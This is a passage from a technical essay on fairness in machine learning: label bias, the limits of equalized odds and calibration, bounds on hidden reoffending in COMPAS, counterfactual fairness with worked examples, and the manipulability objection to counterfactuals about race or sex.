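Adding more features to the dataset would not reveal whether the labels are biased. Any dataset is consistent with the recorded label Y matching the true outcome Y* for everyone. A statistical test is calculated from the dataset alone, so it gives the same result on that dataset whether or not the labels are biased. This applies to every statistical test, including calibration and demographic parity.

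We can sometimes work out f by making more assumptions. Suppose that errors are random within each group and that some applicants in each group have features that make repayment certain. Even these applicants have Y = 1 only a fraction 1 − f of the time, so the highest rate of positive labels at any combination of features equals 1 − f. If the strongest applicants in group 1 have positive labels only half the time, we would conclude that f is 50%. But in the second world, those applicants really do default half the time, so the assumption that some applicants are certain to repay is false.

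Fogliato and colleagues tried this kind of estimate of f, the share of reoffenders who escape arrest, on the COMPAS data. Assuming that some defendants were certain to reoffend, they estimated f at 12% to 18% for white defendants, depending on the type of model. Under the stronger assumption that the features fully determine whether anyone reoffends, the estimate was 54% or 55%. They attribute these results to poor models and to assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. The threefold difference between estimates from the same data suggests that the estimates depend mostly on the assumptions.

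### Two causal stories with the same distribution

Equalized odds has limits even when the labels are perfectly accurate. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed the criterion, constructed two scenarios in which Y is the true outcome and the data are identical, but the fair choice of score seems to differ.

In both scenarios, A and Y take the values −1 and 1, and each group is half the population. R* is the score that predicts Y best, and R̃ is the best score among those that satisfy equalized odds.

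In Scenario I, group membership affects the outcome directly, and the outcome affects a feature X₂, for example a record of financial activity. Another feature, X₁, simply reveals the group, as the language a person speaks at home might. The equations are:

- X₁ = A
- P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay))
- X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1
- R* = X₁ + X₂ = A + X₂
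- R̃ = X₂

Here 88% of one group and 12% of the other have Y = 1. R* is the best score because the odds of Y = 1 depend only on the sum a + X₂. The odds for someone in group a start at exp(2a), and observing X₂ multiplies them by exp(2X₂), which gives exp(2(a + X₂)). R* therefore adds points for belonging to the better-off group. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a kind of profiling, and the intuitively fair score is X₂ alone.

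In Scenario II, group membership affects a feature X₃, such as income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment:

- X₃, for people with A = a, comes from a normal distribution with mean a + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), and otherwise from one with mean a − 1 (both have variance 1)
- P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2xy))
- R* = X₃
- R̃ = X₃ − A

The best score is now income alone, with no direct use of the group. The score that satisfies equalized odds is income with points subtracted for one group and added for the other. Some people would see this adjustment as a justified correction and others as discrimination, but it differs from ignoring the language somebody speaks at home.

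Proposition 6.1 of the paper states that A, Y, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. This follows from three facts. In Scenario I, R* equals A + Y + noise, so within group a it is normal with mean a + 1 or a − 1, with the same probabilities as X₃ in Scenario II. In both scenarios, the odds of Y = 1 given R* are exp(2R*) in either group, and R̃ equals R* − A.

Every statistical criterion must therefore treat the scenarios alike. R* violates equalized odds in both, so the criterion rules out scoring by income as well as profiling. Calibration gives the opposite results. In both scenarios, R* satisfies it, because people with the same score repay equally often in each group, while R̃ violates it. Giving the auditor all three features would not help much, since X₃ could be a raw measurement of income or the sum of X₁ and X₂. To tell the scenarios apart, the auditor would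 have to know what the features mean and how they were produced.

The proposition shows that such a pair of scenarios exists, so no statistical test always works. It does not show that real datasets are usually this ambiguous. It also does not define how the scenarios differ morally, so it relies on the reader's intuition that they do.

### Resolving variables and unresolved discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues supplied a definition. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor then exhibits unresolved discrimination if the causal graph has a directed path from A to the predictor that does not pass through a resolving variable. (A directed path is one that follows the arrows.)

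They illustrate this with a well-known study of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. If we accept the choice of department as a resolving variable, the path sex → department → admission is harmless, and only a path that bypasses department would count as discrimination by the university. Whether to accept it is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the data. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, notes that the cause of women's choices might lie in discriminatory policies within departments or in a climate hostile to women.

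Kilbertus and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that no statistical criterion can in general determine whether the best possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if we know the joint distribution of A, the true label Y and the features, and have agreed which variables are resolving. The same is true of the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

The proof reuses the two scenarios, adding a variable equal to A + X₂ to Scenario I and one equal to X₃ − A to Scenario II so that both have the same columns. Suppose we accept income, X₃, as a resolving variable. In Scenario II, the only path from A to R* is A → X₃ → R*, so no path is unresolved. In Scenario I, the best predictor uses A directly, so the path A → R* is unresolved. Because the two scenarios have identical distributions, any test based only on those distributions must get at least one scenario wrong.

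Treating Y as the resolving variable makes it easier to see how the equalized odds score R̃ differs between the two scenarios. In Scenario I, group membership A affects R̃ = X₂ only through Y. In Scenario II, A also affects R̃ directly, because the formula for R̃ subtracts A. The score satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios but has unresolved discrimination only in Scenario II.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe this choice, with Y as the only resolving variable, as a causal analogue of equalized odds. The analogy shows that equalized odds treats any influence of A that passes through Y as acceptable. Many people would agree to that if Y is repayment. But if Y is an underwriter's decision and the arrow A → Y represents the underwriter's prejudice, treating Y as resolving means accepting that prejudice in advance.

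The theorem may not apply if an assumption called faithfulness fails. A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent, perhaps only when others are held fixed. Faithfulness assumes that the data contain no further independences. It fails when two influences happen to cancel out. Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers income by 10, and a score equals income, plus 10 points for members of group 1. Two paths lead from group membership A to the score, yet the score is independent of A. Someone who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that A has no effect on the score.

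If faithfulness holds, the independences in the data narrow the possible graphs to a Markov equivalence class, a small set of graphs that all imply the same independences. The graphs of the two scenarios are in different classes, so they can produce the same distribution only if faithfulness fails. The theorem might therefore seem to depend on an unlikely coincidence, since nothing forces natural influences to cancel exactly.

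Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors, as both scenarios show. In Scenario I, A affects Y directly, yet Y is independent of A among people with the same R*, because R*, the best possible score, already contains everything that group membership reveals about the outcome. In Scenario II, R̃ depends directly on A, yet is independent of A among people with the same Y, because equalized odds requires it. Faithfulness may be reasonable for raw measurements, but it is a poor assumption about a score that somebody has optimized or corrected. Nor would assuming it help the lender with the 1,000 applicants per group, whose file does not contain Y*.

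### How much hidden reoffending would change the COMPAS findings

Even when nobody can observe Y*, analysts can examine how much the conclusions would change for a given amount of label error, as Fogliato and colleagues did for COMPAS.

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe concerned rearrest. ProPublica objected that black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than white defendants. Many people concluded that these gaps resulted only from the different rates of rearrest, and might disappear if black and white defendants reoffended equally often. Fogliato and colleagues tested that idea by assuming that the groups do reoffend equally often, and that the recorded difference is due to white reoffenders who escaped arrest.

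Their setup assumes, for simplicity, that police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended and that the records for black defendants are accurate. Let α be the proportion of white defendants who reoffended without being caught. It has two parts, α₁ for those COMPAS classified as high-risk and α₀ for those classified as low-risk. Setting α to 0.12 raises the white reoffending rate from 39% to 51%, the same as the black rate.

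Let p₀₁ be the share of white defendants with no rearrest and a high-risk classification, so that the first subscript is Y and the second is Ŷ, and similarly for p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₁₁. Each hidden reoffender moves from the Y = 0 row to the Y* = 1 row. The true false positive rate is therefore

FPR* = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

We do not know α₁, but it must lie between 0 and α. Inserting these extremes gives bounds on each of the true rates:

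- (p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)
- p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)
- PPV ≤ PPV* ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

For white defendants, the recorded false positive rate was 23%, the false negative rate was 48%, and the rearrest rate was 39%. These figures determine all four shares, so we can work out what α = 0.12 would imply.

| Scores of hidden white reoffenders | White FPR | White FNR | White PPV |
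|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden reoffenders (as recorded) | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All low-risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| Same mix as rearrested white defendants | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All high-risk | 4% | 37% | 94% |

The third row is the case of random errors, and the mixture formula gives the same 16%. Even the highest value in the FPR column is well below ProPublica's figure for black defendants, which was nearly twice the white rate of 23%. If both groups reoffended at the same rate, the gap in false positive rates would remain, and with random errors it would be considerably larger than the one ProPublica reported.

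Fogliato and colleagues also prove that the gaps in false positive and false negative rates cannot both be smaller than recorded. The false positive gap is smaller only if fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high-risk scores, and the false negative gap is smaller only if more than about 52% did. Between these cut-offs, both gaps are wider than recorded. The cut-offs come from the recorded error rates and do not depend on α.

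Northpointe's evidence is fragile as well. It relied on similar PPVs for the two groups, but if the errors were random, the white PPV would rise from 59% to 77%. Northpointe had also argued that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups as measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The recorded AUC was about 0.69 for each group. With α at 0.12, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Calibration could fail with much less hidden reoffending. In one test, 20 hidden white reoffenders were enough when all of them had a score of 8 out of 10.

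Label bias could also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, and found that it overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. If just 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, and they were distributed in a particular way across the risk scores, the same score would be calibrated for reoffending. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might introduce bias.

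These calculations assume that only white reoffenders are hidden. The bounds don't need this assumption because they hold for each group separately, and α can also stand for the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants. But if both groups have hidden reoffenders, the direction of the change in the gap depends on how many there are in each group and how they scored. For assault and robbery, recorded arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, so white reoffenders may even be less likely than others to be hidden. The widest bounds are probably too pessimistic, because they require every hidden reoffender to be on the same side of the threshold. In simulations, Fogliato and colleagues found that hidden reoffenders tended to be spread across the range of scores.

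### When equalized odds is informative

Hardt and colleagues present equalized odds as a way to find problems that need closer investigation, not as a test that can certify a model as fair. They advise choosing a reliable outcome, warn that its measurement may itself be biased, and say that neither passing nor failing is proof. Much of the criticism above is therefore aimed at a use they had already advised against, although auditors do not always follow that advice.

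If the label is trustworthy, equalized odds can show whether the model's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, which matters whatever the causal story is. Suppose that a lender approves everyone with R* above 1. In both Scenario I and Scenario II, among people who would repay, it approves 84% of one group and 16% of the other. In Scenario II the lender looks only at income, and one can argue that it has done nothing wrong, but a reliable borrower in the poorer group still has a far smaller chance of getting a loan. A causal analysis could explain this disparity but would not reduce it.

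Equalized odds also gives the lender a reason to improve a score that works poorly for a small group. Under a single cut-off, the burden of such a score falls mostly on the group's reliable borrowers. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts this burden to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better features, whereas applicants cannot improve the lender's predictions.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested equalized odds on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. With a single cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups than for white people. Equalized odds requires the lender to classify every group as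 poorly as the one for which the score works worst, so it left 80.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity and 99.3% for the single cut-off.

A missed payment is a much better label for this purpose than an underwriter's opinion. It does not depend on what anyone thought of the borrower, and because it covers all of a person's accounts, it depends less on any one lender's decisions. It can still reflect earlier injustice, such as discrimination by employers. Equalized odds would not detect that, because it treats the label as correct when counting errors.

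Error rates can also reveal the effects of label bias if the test labels are more accurate than the training labels. In the label-flipping experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group changed markedly in every dataset. The experiments used the original labels for testing, and using flipped labels could have hidden part of that damage. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore benefit more from obtaining correct labels for a modest test set than from computing further fairness measures on the existing labels.

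## Counterfactual fairness and whether it removes label bias

An auditor who cannot get better labels might instead model how discrimination entered the records and build a predictor that leaves it out. Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness as a method of this kind, describing it as fitting the label while "removing historical biases as a by-product". Whether it removes these biases depends on how they entered the label.

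### The definition

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features X = x and protected attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take. The brackets mean that we fix A at the stated value and recompute everything downstream of it, including the features and the prediction. Both sides are conditional on the person's actual features and group, because those are our evidence about the background factors U. The definition therefore compares one person with themselves in another group.

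The lender that approves anyone with an income of at least 45 violates counterfactual fairness. It refused the rural applicant from group 1, who earned 38, but would have approved the same applicant in group 0, where they would have earned 48.

It might seem simpler to require that religion have no effect on approvals on average:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1))

Requiring group membership to have zero average effect on decisions is weaker than requiring counterfactual fairness for each individual. For example, a lender might approve members of group 0 only if they are urban and members of group 1 only if they are rural. If half of all applicants are urban and half are rural, the lender would approve 50% of them whether everyone were in group 0 or everyone were in group 1. The average effect is zero, even though every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the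 other group.

Breaking the figures down by region would expose this lender, but no breakdown would work if the reversal depended on something nobody recorded. Kusner and colleagues call the reply that such perfect balancing is unlikely "a counterfactual claim in disguise", because it concerns what would have happened to individuals. They prefer to state such assumptions openly.

### What a fair predictor may use

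The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to make the predictor a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. A descendant of A is anything that A affects, directly or through other variables. By a lemma in the same paper, such a predictor is counterfactually fair, because changing A alters only its descendants. All other variables keep the values we inferred for this person, so any function of them stays the same too.

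A fair predictor can still use descendants of A if the influence of A cancels out. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Let U be aggressiveness, X the strength of a person's preference for red cars, and Y their accident rate. With invented coefficients, the equations might be

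X = 2A + U

Y = 3U

If the insurer removes race from its data and predicts accidents from X alone, it overcharges group 1, because changing a person from A = 0 to A = 1 raises X by 2 and so raises the prediction. If the insurer instead runs an ordinary regression on both X and A, it gets 3X − 6A, which equals 3U. This predictor is counterfactually fair even though its formula contains race, because the race term cancels the effect of race on X.

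Two people with the same taste in cars can now pay different premiums. At X = 5, a member of group 1 has U = 3 and a predicted accident rate of 9, while a member of group 0 has U = 5 and a predicted rate of 15. The predictions differ because the two drivers differ in aggressiveness. This doesn't violate counterfactual fairness, because neither driver's prediction would change if their own race had been different.

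### The learning algorithm and its assumptions

Most background factors are not recorded in the data, so the developer has to infer them. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, takes a dataset and a complete causal model as input.

1. For each person in the training data, use the causal model to work out which values of U are plausible given their features and group. Draw several values at random from that distribution.
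2. Replace the person's record with several copies, one for each value drawn.
3. Train a predictor on the enlarged dataset. Its inputs are U and any recorded features that are not descendants of A, and its target is the label Y.
4. For a new person, infer U from their features and group in the same way, and report the average of the resulting predictions.

The first step cannot use the person's own label as evidence about U, because a new applicant has no label yet. The developer can still use labels to fit the causal model beforehand.

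How much the developer has to assume depends on the kind of model. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

**Level 1** uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. The developer needs to know which features A affects, but not how. The drawback is that race or sex may affect nearly every recorded feature, which would leave few to use.

**Level 2** adds hidden variables, such as a student's ability, that partly determine the recorded features. The developer chooses these variables from knowledge of the subject and treats whatever they leave unexplained as chance. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, study a version in which the counterfactual person has the same ability but the chance part is drawn again. They prove that counterfactual fairness then means that predictions have the same distribution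 in every group among people of equal ability. Their proof assumes that ability can be determined exactly from the features and group together.

**Level 3** assumes that hidden variables and equations determine every feature completely. Developers commonly write each feature as a function of its causes plus an error term. They then calculate each person's error terms and use them as inputs, which extracts the most information from the features.

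Even a perfect experiment could not confirm a Level 3 model. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, construct two models with the same causal graph and the same distribution of data that disagree about whether an outcome is counterfactually fair. A similar pair for income, with U symmetric around zero, would be

X = 50 − 10A + U

X = 50 − 10A + U if A = 0, and 50 − 10A − U if A = 1

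Both equations give the same distribution of incomes in each group, and would do so even if we could assign A at random. But they give different counterfactual incomes for the same person. If someone in group 1 earns 48, then U is 8 under the first equation, and they would have earned 58 in group 0. Under the second, U is −8, and they would have earned 42. Under the first equation, people who do well in one group would also do well in the other, which is plausible but untestable. Kusner and colleagues accept this, and recommend treating such models as conjectures that new data may overturn.

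A wrong causal model can make the predictor unfair. For example, *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, a 2023 paper, describes a case where the assumed graph omits an arrow from the protected attribute to a feature. The method then uses that feature as if the protected attribute did not affect it.

### Predicting grades in law school

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their college grades (GPA) and law school entrance exam score (LSAT). Race and sex were the protected attributes. The researchers believed that race and sex affected both GPA and LSAT, so neither feature could be used at Level 1.

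At Level 2 they assumed a hidden variable K, which they called knowledge. K has a normal distribution and is independent of race and sex. College grades, the LSAT score and first-year grades each depend on K, race and sex. After fitting this model, they inferred K for each student and predicted first-year grades from K alone.

At Level 3 they predicted GPA and LSAT scores separately from race and sex. The only inputs to the final predictor were the residuals, the differences between students' actual and predicted results. A student whose grades are average for their race and sex therefore has a GPA residual of zero, whatever that average is.

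They trained on 80% of the students and measured the root mean squared error on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5% and 6% higher than the full model's, which Kusner and colleagues call a small sacrifice of accuracy. But the errors are measured against recorded first-year grades, which the researchers themselves considered biased by race and sex, so we cannot tell from the table how much real accuracy the fair predictors lose.

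The researchers then checked whether the full and unaware predictors were counterfactually fair. They assumed the fitted Level 2 model was true, generated students from it, changed the students' race or sex, and regenerated their grades and scores. A fair predictor should have the same distribution of predictions before and after the change. The full model's distributions differed whenever race changed. The unaware model showed a similar but smaller shift. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, because sex had only a very weak effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model.

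Under the assumed model, a clear difference between the distributions is good evidence of a violation. Matching distributions are weaker evidence of fairness because individual gains and losses could cancel out, as they could when the average effect is zero. For sex, the small coefficients are therefore more convincing evidence of fairness than the plots.

The main limitation is that the "truth" in this test was the researchers' own model. They anticipated the criticism that their method would obviously do well in a world built to its assumptions. They considered it unwarranted because researchers normally assess causal methods in simulations where the assumptions hold, and because the aim was to see how the method behaves with limited data. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but leaves open whether "knowledge" in the model corresponds to anything in the students, and whether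 race affects grades as the equations state. Later experiments can inherit the same assumptions, as *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) does by adopting the same structural equations for the law school data.

Results also vary between datasets. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) likewise reports large disparities for the full and unaware models on the law school data, and closer distributions for the counterfactual model. On two datasets of student performance, one for mathematics and one for Portuguese, the differences were relatively small for every model.

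### Students who never reached the dataset

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, object to the law school model on other grounds. If the background factors are independent of sex, and sex shares no causes with the other variables, the data should look as if sex had been assigned at random. The men in the dataset would then, on average, have had the same grades and scores as the women in it if they had been born female. But some of those men might never have applied to law school if they had been born female, and in the 1950s most would probably not have gone to college.

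Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that halves the time a student can work. A disabled student who still reaches law school is probably exceptional, but the model would treat an average disabled applicant as equivalent to an average applicant without the disability. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva points out that if a disability can only lower scores, a disabled applicant would have scored at least as well without it, so a sensible fair predictor should rank that applicant at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same score.

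Both arguments are right in the following invented example. Suppose merit is 60, 80 or 100, with each value equally common in each group, and the disability lowers scores by 20. Only people who score at least 60 apply.

- Applicants without the disability have scores of 60, 80 and 100, with an average of 80.
- Applicants with the disability have scores of 60 and 80, with an average of 70. Those with a merit of 60 would have scored 40, so they did not apply.

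A Level 3 model fitted to the applicants estimates the effect of the disability as 10 points, half the true figure. As Silva argues, a disabled applicant with a score of 80 gets a better residual (+10) than a non-disabled applicant with the same score (0). But the disabled applicant's merit is 100, and a non-disabled applicant of equal merit gets +20. The model corrects for only half of the disadvantage because the data don't include the people who would have revealed the other half.

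### A case where the method removes the bias

We can now test the claim about label bias directly. Let U be an employee's merit, which is independent of A, and let the label be a supervisor's rating:

Y = U − dA

The supervisor deducts d points from everybody in group 1. Merit is the outcome of interest, so Y* = U, and the label bias is −dA.

Suppose the deduction from group 1's ratings is d = 10 and the groups are equally large. An employee from group 1 with a merit of 70 gets a rating of 60, and one from group 0 with a merit of 65 gets 65. A model that reproduces the ratings ranks the second employee higher. A counterfactually fair model may use only merit, U. The best prediction of Y from U is U − 5, because the average deduction across both groups is 5. The predictions are therefore 65 and 60, which rank the employees by merit. The same holds for any d, so the ranking is unbiased even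 though the model learned from biased ratings.

The employer still has to infer merit from evidence such as a work sample. If the people who grade the sample are also prejudiced, the causal model has to correct for that too. This is possible if merit is assumed to be independent of A, because any average difference in ratings between the groups must then come from prejudice. The ratings alone cannot confirm this assumption, just as the lender's file could not show whether its labels were biased.

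### When group membership affects the true outcome

Counterfactual fairness removed the label bias in the supervisor example because A had no effect on merit. In general, counterfactual fairness removes the effect of A on the predictions, whereas label bias is the difference between Y and Y*. If A also affects Y*, removing A's effect is not the same as removing label bias.

Health spending could be such a case. Suppose worse living conditions make members of group 1 sicker, so that their need for care is Y* = U + A. Suppose also that poor access to care lowers their spending, so that Y = U − A. A model that reproduces spending understates the need of group 1 by 2 points relative to group 0. A counterfactually fair model gives the same prediction to everybody with the same U, but it still understates the relative need of group 1 by 1 point, because it removes the effect of living conditions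 on health along with the effect of poor access on spending. If the programme exists to help the sickest patients, a better label would be a more complete solution.

Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, gives an example in which the effect of the protected attribute A seems legitimate. A transport department issues driving licences based on predicted accidents, which it calculates from measured driving ability. Severe visual impairment reduces driving ability. The predictions violate counterfactual fairness because a visually impaired applicant would have got a different prediction without the impairment. Yet few people would call the predictions unfair. Beigang proposes instead that the effect of a protected attribute on the prediction should not exceed its effect on the outcome being predicted.

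This proposal handles the licence example well, but is vulnerable to label bias. If we treat the supervisor's rating as the outcome, group membership lowers it by 10 points, and the proposal allows a model to include the whole deduction in its predictions. Beigang's condition therefore requires a trustworthy outcome, or at least a good estimate of how A affects it.

The effect of A on the outcome can also be real but unjust, as when prejudiced customers make a business owner more likely to default. A counterfactually fair prediction ignores that extra risk, but the owner still faces it. Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining applicants by the fair one. Silva also suggests spreading the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, so that it does not fall mostly on the borrower.

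### A case where the bias remains

Suppose now that officials deduct a point for living in a particular neighbourhood. Let N be 1 for its residents and 0 for everybody else:

Y = U − N

Merit U is again independent of A and has an average of zero. 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the neighbourhood. A past segregation policy produced this pattern, but A does not cause N in the model, so changing a person's group would not change where they live.

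The predictor Ŷ = U − N uses only non-descendants of A, so by the lemma it is counterfactually fair. It also reproduces every biased label exactly. The average prediction is −0.8 in group 1 and −0.2 in group 0, a gap of 0.6 between groups of equal merit. Comparing the group averages would reveal this gap, but the counterfactual criterion allows it.

The lender in the opening example has the same problem. Region affects religion in that example, not the other way round, so the lender can calculate the income each applicant would have in group 0, which is 60 − 20Z + U, and approve anyone for whom it is at least 45. No decision would change if the applicant's religion were different. The lender would still approve 72% of group 0 and 48% of group 1, because more of group 1 lives in the countryside.

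Plecko and Bareinboim consider this a serious weakness, and mention redlining, in which lenders reject applications because of the applicant's postcode. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They write that if it seems wrong to use a cause of A, the list of protected attributes is incomplete. They expect such a list to normally include the causes of everything on it. For example, if race is protected, the mother's race should be too.

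This reply works for the lender. Once region is protected, the lender may no longer use it. Removing the effects of religion and region from income leaves 60 + U, which has the same distribution in both groups. The reply can also work for the neighbourhood example if we treat the segregation policy that influenced both A and N as protected. N is then a descendant of a protected variable, so the predictor has to rely on U alone.

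The reply is harder to apply when the file includes neither the policy nor the neighbourhood. Suppose the only feature is a school grade, X = U − N. A student with X = −1 might have a merit of −1 and live elsewhere, or have a merit of 0 and live in the neighbourhood. The developer could try subtracting each group's average, which adds 0.8 to every grade in group 1 and 0.2 to every grade in group 0. This closes the gap between the group averages but misjudges individuals. Members of group 1 who live elsewhere gain 0.8 although they lost nothing, and members of group 0 who live in the neighbourhood get back only 0.2 of the point they lost. Among people of equal merit, the gap between these two sets grows from 1 point to 1.6.

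A proper correction would require measuring N or modelling how the unmeasured policy affected each feature. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that measuring all the causes of a protected attribute is rarely feasible. In the COMPAS data, for example, race is associated with age and sex, but the dataset does not include the possible common causes. Fawkes and colleagues add that including the parents' race only moves the problem back a generation, since the parents' race is also correlated with wealth, education and neighbourhood. When a common cause remains unmeasured, the developer can at best calculate how much harm it might do. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) provides tools for this calculation.

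Silva has since written that protecting the causes of A "was never a fundamental property" of counterfactual fairness, and takes responsibility for the confusing wording in the original paper. On this account, developers may add a cause of A to the list after studying the causal model, and whether to do so is a value judgement. This makes the definition consistent, but the definition alone does not remove the neighbourhood bias, because somebody first has to recognize that the neighbourhood deduction is unjust and decide to protect against it.

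### Policing practices as a background factor

In Kusner and colleagues' example of label bias, a city wants to estimate crime by neighbourhood to allocate police. It has data on each resident's race A and neighbourhood X, and a label Y for whether the resident has an arrest record. Race affects neighbourhood because housing is segregated, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. The background factor U covers the socioeconomic conditions and policing practices that influence both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested. The causal arrows are A → X, U → X, X → Y and U → Y.

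Equal opportunity would not fix the unfairness, because it takes the arrest labels as given. The researchers recommend modelling differences in enforcement with U and predicting from U instead of directly from the neighbourhood. This removes the path from race through neighbourhood to arrest.

But U includes policing practices. Suppose it is the sum of a person's tendency to offend, C, and their exposure to police, E. Someone with C = 1 and E = 3 has the same U as someone with C = 3 and E = 1. A predictor based on U gives them the same score, although one is three times as inclined to offend. The predictor is counterfactually fair but still predicts arrests instead of offences.

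If exposure to police is unrelated to race, this is an error in the label but not a racial bias. If the police patrol some groups more heavily for reasons other than the neighbourhoods in the register, then U is related to race, contrary to the model. When that relationship comes from an unmeasured common cause, the problem is the same as in the neighbourhood case, and a predictor that uses U can carry the bias into its scores. To remove the bias, the city would have to separate C from E, which it cannot do with arrest records alone.

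A second study in the same paper has a similar difficulty. The researchers analysed 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. Their model contains a hidden variable, "criminality", which is independent of race, and in the model both affect whether officers frisk, search, arrest or use force against someone, and whether they find a weapon. According to the fitted model, the 5,659 arrests would have fallen to 3,722 if all the men had been white, and risen to 6,439 if all had been Black Hispanic.

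Criminality is counterfactually fair by construction, but apart from the weapon finds, it is inferred from what officers chose to do. It therefore partly measures whatever officers respond to besides race, such as clothing or location. The data also leave out everyone the police did not stop. Kusner and colleagues say that the model has no solid theoretical basis and that they include it only to illustrate the analysis.

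### Fair predictors that are useless or fit the wrong target

A predictor that tosses a coin for each applicant satisfies counterfactual fairness, because every applicant has a 50% chance of a positive prediction, whatever their actual or counterfactual group. The original definition deliberately sets no standard for how good a predictor has to be. Silva accepts the coin toss as a fair predictor with a high error, and describes the criterion as a filter on information. The developer first decides what information the predictor may use, then finds the most accurate predictor within that limit.

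Accuracy in the second step means agreement with the recorded label, so the filter cannot correct label errors that are related to permitted information. The model that deducts a point for living in a certain neighbourhood perfectly fits its labels, so better optimization would not remove the deduction.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, investigate when the fair predictor that best fits biased data is also the most accurate one in an unbiased population. They assume that neither A nor Y affects the other, and that any association between them comes from how the data arose. They prove that the two predictors coincide if the association comes from selecting people on their features, or if it comes from selecting on the label and the overall share of positive labels is the same in both populations. They find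 no such simple condition for errors in the label itself. The training data contain Y and not Y*, so the result depends on how Y* was turned into Y, and the supervisor's constant deduction is a favourable special case.

In a later paper, Silva is more cautious about labels than the original paper was. Silva describes the purpose of counterfactual fairness as blocking A's influence on the features, not on Y, which the developer cannot change. Silva also advises against training on past decisions believed to be biased, even with a fairness constraint. A law school would do better to predict applicants' first-year grades and then make offers by an explicit rule than to train a model on its old offers. The same advice would apply to a lender whose only labels are its underwriters' approvals and refusals.

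## What it means to suppose a person had been of another race or sex

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Membership in another group is easy to suppose in the equations, where we replace the equation for A with a constant. It is harder to say what would have to happen to a real person for the new equation to be true of them. Some statisticians doubt that any change to a person would make it true, and some philosophers and legal scholars go further and argue that the idea of such a change is incoherent.

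### The manipulability objection

The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), defined the effect of a treatment as the difference between a person's outcomes with and without it. A drug fits this definition, since anyone who took it could have gone without. In Holland's view, race and sex do not fit, because a person whose race or sex changed would no longer be the same person. Holland and his colleague Donald Rubin summarized the principle as "no causation without manipulation". Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, notes that the manipulation only has to be possible in theory. Holland accepts treatments that nobody could carry out for physical or ethical reasons.

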